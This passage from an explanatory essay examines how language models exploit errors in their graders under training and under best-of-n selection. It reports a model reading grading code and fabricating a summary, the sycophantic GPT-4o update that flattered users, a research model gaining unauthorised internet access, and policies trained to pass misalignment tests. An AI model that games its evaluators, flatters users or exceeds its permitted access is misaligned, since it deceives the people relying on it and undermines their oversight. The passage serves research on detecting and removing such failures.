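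The model that Marks and colleagues trained exploited errors that its evaluator had never made. The 52 reward-model errors they taught it were fictional. They did not use a real reward model for reinforcement learning, because real ones penalize these behaviors. The automatic scoring they used instead gave no points for five held-out errors, but the model exploited those too. Adding an ordinary reward model at run time and using best-of-n would probably have helped to remove the unwanted chocolate.

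The same is true of the coding preferences, which the researchers made up. A model that acts on its idea of a grader exploits the errors it believes the grader makes. Some of these beliefs may come from training, such as the belief that tests can't detect a program with hard-coded answers. Others may come from text, including published research on the faults of reward models. Either kind of belief can be wrong, and the model can apply it to tasks that its real evaluator never scored.

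Conversely, a policy probably will not exploit a real grader error that it has neither met in training nor read about, such as Skywork-V2-8B's preference for triple spacing. These experiments give no evidence that a policy running alone could discover such a quirk, whereas best-of-n could find it by sampling an answer that happened to have it.

The experiments also don't test whether models search thoroughly for high-scoring answers, which is the part of the theory that matters most for extreme solutions. In each test, the researchers told the model what the grader preferred, in documents or in the prompt, and then checked whether it complied. A model can comply, for example by choosing the style of quotation marks it believes the grader prefers, without searching for the grader's worst mistake. The researchers did not give a model more time to think and measure whether it found stranger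 answers that scored higher by its own estimate, as a thorough search would.

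## When failures appear and what it takes to remove them

With unlimited training, moving the evaluator into training would affect only the timing of failures. In practice, that timing matters because developers can notice an error that appears in training before anyone uses the system. If they miss it, every user gets the same faulty policy, and they can't remove the error by disconnecting the evaluator because the deployed system no longer has one.

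### Scattered and repeated failures

Suppose a million people each ask a different question, and each question has the same three kinds of answer as in the earlier example. The same exploit works on every question.

| System | Exploits per million answers | Chance that asking again gives the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Best-of-16 | 15,900 | 1.6% |
| Policy trained at β = 0.2 | 18,900 | 1.9% |
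| Policy trained at β = 0.1 | 198,000 | 20% |
| Policy trained at β = 0.05 | 973,000 | 97% |

With best-of-16, there is no pattern in who gets the exploit, and anyone who asks again will almost certainly get a better answer. With the policy trained at β = 0.05, nearly everyone gets the exploit, and asking again rarely helps.

Best-of-n can multiply an answer's probability by at most n, because n draws give it only n chances to appear, while training has no such limit. But a trained policy doesn't always repeat the same exploit, and at β = 0.2 its exploits are about as rare and scattered as those from best-of-16. Run-time selection can also fail consistently if the base policy already tends to produce the exploit. If the base policy writes the exploit in 10% of its answers about recipes, best-of-16 returns it for 81% of recipe questions.

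A policy that has learned an exploit repeats it wherever it has learned that the exploit applies. Empty openers like "Solution" could appear in answers to almost any question. Invented vital signs would appear only in clinical notes, but they could appear at every hospital that uses the policy, and a second opinion from the same policy would probably contain them too.

Whether scattered failures are better depends on the harm. Suppose a training run has a 1.6% chance of producing a policy that always gives the exploit, and otherwise produces one that never does. On average, this causes as many exploits per million answers as best-of-16. But best-of-16 is practically certain to produce thousands, while the training run will probably produce none and has a small chance of producing a million.

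The training run is the better choice if one exploit could do irreparable damage, such as deleting a company's only backup, while best-of-16 is better if people can cope with occasional bad answers but not with a million at once. With the training run, a single test question would also reveal the problem before release.

### Testing before release

Developers can test a finished policy on as many questions as they like, and releasing it doesn't change its weights. They can also decide not to release it. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior.

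This advantage over run-time selection is limited, because best-of-16 with a fixed policy and a fixed reward model is also a fixed system, which developers can test in the same way with 16 times the compute. The advantage matters when someone changes the amount of search. If a company raises n from 16 to 1,000 for its paying customers, the exploit's share in the example rises from 1.6% to 63%, and developers would have had little warning from the tests at n = 16.

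Policies that reason before answering have a milder form of the same problem. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested language models on eight kinds of task where they could score well by doing something unintended. In one, a model had to summarize a set of articles, but one of the files was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grading code, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary for the empty file.

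All six models tested at both low and high reasoning effort exploited such flaws more often at high effort. However, the uncertainty ranges overlapped for three of the models, and every model exploited them less often at high effort on at least one task. Developers who test only at low effort may underestimate how often users will see the problem at high effort.

Random testing also misses rare failures. If 1,000 answers contain no exploit, the developers can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3%. If a product gives one answer a week to each of 500 million users, that could still mean 1.5 million exploits a week. A failure that always occurs on one narrow topic is just as easy to miss. If the topic comes up in one question out of 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 questions has a 90% chance of leaving it out. But once a user reports the failure, developers can reproduce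 it at will, which is much harder when failures are scattered across topics.

Testing a finished policy also comes too late for anything an agent does during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a pause in training the company's most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

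In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. OpenAI had already updated the model several times since its launch, and the new policy had passed most of its tests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

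| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | The release is complete |
| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI concludes that the model is not behaving as intended, and changes its system prompt late that night |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI starts returning users to the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

The update combined several changes, including adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

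OpenAI called its explanation of the cause an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". The model's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. In an earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI often tests small training changes separately and then combines them, and each of these had looked beneficial by itself. A simple calculation shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the main reward takes 1 point off a flattering answer and user feedback adds 2. If feedback has 20% of the total weight, flattery still costs the policy 0.4 points. At 40%, it earns 0.2 points. Two changes that each gave feedback another 20% would both pass a separate test, but together they would teach the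 policy to flatter. (The numbers are invented.)

Before the release, automated tests of the model's behavior generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically report sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model based on the favorable test results, despite the testers' impressions.

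So the fault already existed, and moving the evaluator into training gave OpenAI a real chance to find it before release, but doing so required a test that could detect it. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when A/B results are good.

### Checking a policy with the evaluator that trained it

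The A/B test measured, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of ratings the update had added to the reward. If users tend to approve of flattery, training on their ratings will produce more of it, and testing with their ratings will make the added flattery look like an improvement. OpenAI wrote only that its A/B tests lacked the right signals, but this overlap seems likely to be part of the reason.

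An evaluator's score for an answer is the true score plus an error. Training can raise the evaluator's score by improving the answer or by increasing the error, and a developer can't distinguish the two using the same evaluator. A developer who used the reward model from the three-answer example to check the policy trained at β = 0.05 would see an almost perfect score, although 97% of the policy's answers are exploits. Gao and colleagues' overoptimization curves show a similar gap between the evaluator's score and the true score.

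Testing a policy on new questions can't rule out that it exploits its judge's errors if the same judge scores the answers. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), a language model judged a policy's answers in training and then scored its answers to questions held out from training. The held-out scores rose too, which is evidence that the policy had not just memorized answers to the training questions. But an exploit that works on many questions would also raise those scores, and the paper acknowledges that it has no independent measurements of the judge's reliability.

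Scoring a policy with a different judge helps show whether it improved or only learned the quirks of the judge used in training. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) treats the training score as uninformative on this question because it will rise in either case. The researchers had two judges from other model families score the final answers without the criteria used in training, and the gains held up.

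*Judging the Judges* (2026) shows how much the choice of judge can matter. The researchers trained policies with different language models as judges. GPT-4o-mini, one of those judges, and GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from a different family, then graded the same saved answers to 3,931 health questions.

| Judge used in training | Score from GPT-4o-mini | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
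| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 33.8 | 33.2 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.6 | 28.5 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.0 | 29.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 30.8 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 33.5 | 28.5 | 5.1 |

GPT-4o-mini scored the policy it had trained very slightly above the one DeepSeek had trained, but the outside judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, scored it clearly below DeepSeek's. GLM-5.3-Flash gave every policy a lower score, so it may simply be stricter, but strictness alone wouldn't make some drops so much larger than others. The policy trained by GPT-4o dropped most, which suggests that related models share errors, so a judge from the same family isn't much of an independent check.

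The effect was too small to overturn the main result. A policy trained with a combination of judges ranked first under both graders, and the order of the others stayed roughly the same.

The same reasoning applies to tests for dangerous behavior. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* compares two ways of looking for a French speaker. In the first, someone asks strangers to translate a phrase, and the first person who can do it probably speaks French. In the second, someone puts up a poster offering £1,000,000 to the first person who can say a certain phrase in French. Anyone who walks past can look the phrase up, so the winner is no more likely to speak French than anyone else who saw the poster.

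Suppose that 90% of training runs produce a sound policy, and that a certain test passes 95% of sound policies and 20% of faulty ones. A policy that passes then has a 98% chance of being sound. If the developers train against the test until faulty policies pass as often as sound ones, that chance is only 90%, the same as before the test.

The post also considers the objection that real tests may be too weak and sound policies too rare. If only 1% of policies are sound, and these are just twice as likely to pass as the others, a policy that passes has only about a 2% chance of being sound. A reserved test is more informative than one used in training, but passing it may not be enough to show that a policy is sound.

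Developers who reject a policy, change the training and try again are also selecting policies that pass, so even a reserved test gradually becomes less useful. But this is much weaker optimization than training against the test, which would adjust the policy's weights at every update. By the formula for best-of-n, keeping the best of five trained policies moves the distribution of policies by at most 0.8 nats.

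A policy learns nothing from a test that is kept out of training. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post about French speakers, argues that developers have many imperfect measures of good behavior, and should train on some and keep others in reserve. Their choice affects how well they can measure the result and how much it costs to retrain. OpenAI's new tests for sycophancy are an example. Using them as rewards might reduce flattery sooner, but would make them less useful for deciding whether to release the model.

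### The goblins in ChatGPT

A year after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) described how ChatGPT had started to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. This fault was much less serious than the one in the GPT-4o update, but it took longer to remove.

OpenAI first clearly noticed the pattern in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, although it may have started earlier. Users had complained that the model was overly familiar, so OpenAI looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked the team to include them in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Neither increase seemed alarming at the time.

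The habit grew more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced it to a feature that let users choose a personality for ChatGPT. One choice, "Nerdy", came with instructions to be playful and to use language to undercut pretension. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per answer as other responses.

The instructions partly explained this, but OpenAI also suspected the training. It used Codex to help compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

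OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet a third of the goblin mentions were in answers written without them. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions, though the rates themselves could still have been far apart. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general behavior.

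The evidence for this is good but circumstantial. OpenAI did not report training a second model without the Nerdy reward, which would have been the most direct test. It also described the reward as one of many small incentives that shape a model. Still, policy gradient theory makes the account plausible, because playful answers probably already mentioned goblins occasionally, and training strengthens common errors first.

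If ChatGPT had instead used the biased Nerdy reward as a run-time evaluator to pick the best of several drafts, only Nerdy users would have seen the extra goblins, and the problem would have ended when OpenAI retired the personality.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

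### How errors pass to later models

OpenAI describes a loop that could explain how the habit grew. The reward favored a playful style, and some playful answers contained creatures, so the model began to write about creatures more often. Developers then reused some of its outputs for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthened the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and further investigation found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

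It isn't clear how much these examples affected GPT-5.5. Its training began before OpenAI found the faulty reward, so the reward may also have affected it directly. Either way, fixing the earlier model was not enough to fix GPT-5.5.

Run-time evaluators can also start this kind of loop if a company trains its next model on the answers that best-of-n selected. Those answers stay in the training data even if the selector is later switched off.

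A text search for a word like "goblin" finds most of the affected examples, but someone still has to judge which matches are harmless, as most uses of "frog" that OpenAI found were. Other errors may leave nothing to search for. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a judge can pass on a preference to a policy that receives only its scores. They trained two small language models to write lists of invented words or plain numbers. The judge was usually a copy of the same model, prompted or fine-tuned to like a particular animal.

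Kim and Choi compared runs whose judges favored different animals. In 17 of 48 settings, the policy's preference shifted detectably toward its judge's animal, even in some settings where the policy had output only numbers. Removing the part of the scores that differed between the two judges removed the effect. They also found that judges favoring rude, harsh or persuasive answers could pass these tendencies on to the policy's answers.

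The effects were small. A shift of the size used as an illustration changes the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and in several settings the animal the policy chose did not change. The experiment also detected no transfer from judges from another model family. It shows that developers who use an existing model to judge its successor can't rule out inheritance just by filtering the text, but the results are too limited to show that leading models pick up serious faults this way.

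### Removing an error

Switching off a faulty run-time evaluator takes effect with the next request. In the three-answer example, ending best-of-16 reduces the exploit's share of answers from 1.6% to 0.1%. But it also brings back the poor answers the evaluator had been rejecting, so the average true score falls from 0.48 to 0.30. The developers may well prefer to keep the evaluator running while they prepare a better one, which they can install without retraining the policy.

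None of this works on an error in a policy's weights. OpenAI could fix GPT-4o in about a day because it still had the previous version to roll back to, and users lost little except the update's improvements. A rollback is a worse option when the new model is far more capable than the old one, or when the old one has the same fault. GPT-5.4 also wrote about goblins, so returning to it would not have removed them completely. A developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the downloaded copies.

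A corrective prompt is faster. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt on the Sunday night, before the rollback began. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it added an instruction that, according to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The instruction leaves the learned habit in the weights. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the creature references.

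Prompts also work less reliably against more serious faults. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that explicitly telling models not to exploit particular features of a task greatly reduced the behavior but did not eliminate it. They also compared four open models with versions of the same models that had further training, including reinforcement learning for reasoning. On tasks the researchers had built, the further-trained versions exploited flaws 32% to 170% more often. The average increase was 43% on non-coding tasks and 301% on coding tasks, perhaps because much of the models' training had involved code. Developers can write instructions only against behavior that someone has noticed, and this training seems to make exploitation more common across many tasks.

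Retraining is the most thorough repair, but it works only if the developers have found the cause. About four months after it first noticed the goblins, OpenAI removed the reward that favored creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. A careless repair can leave even a known error in place, as the first attempt to correct the judge of clinical notes showed.
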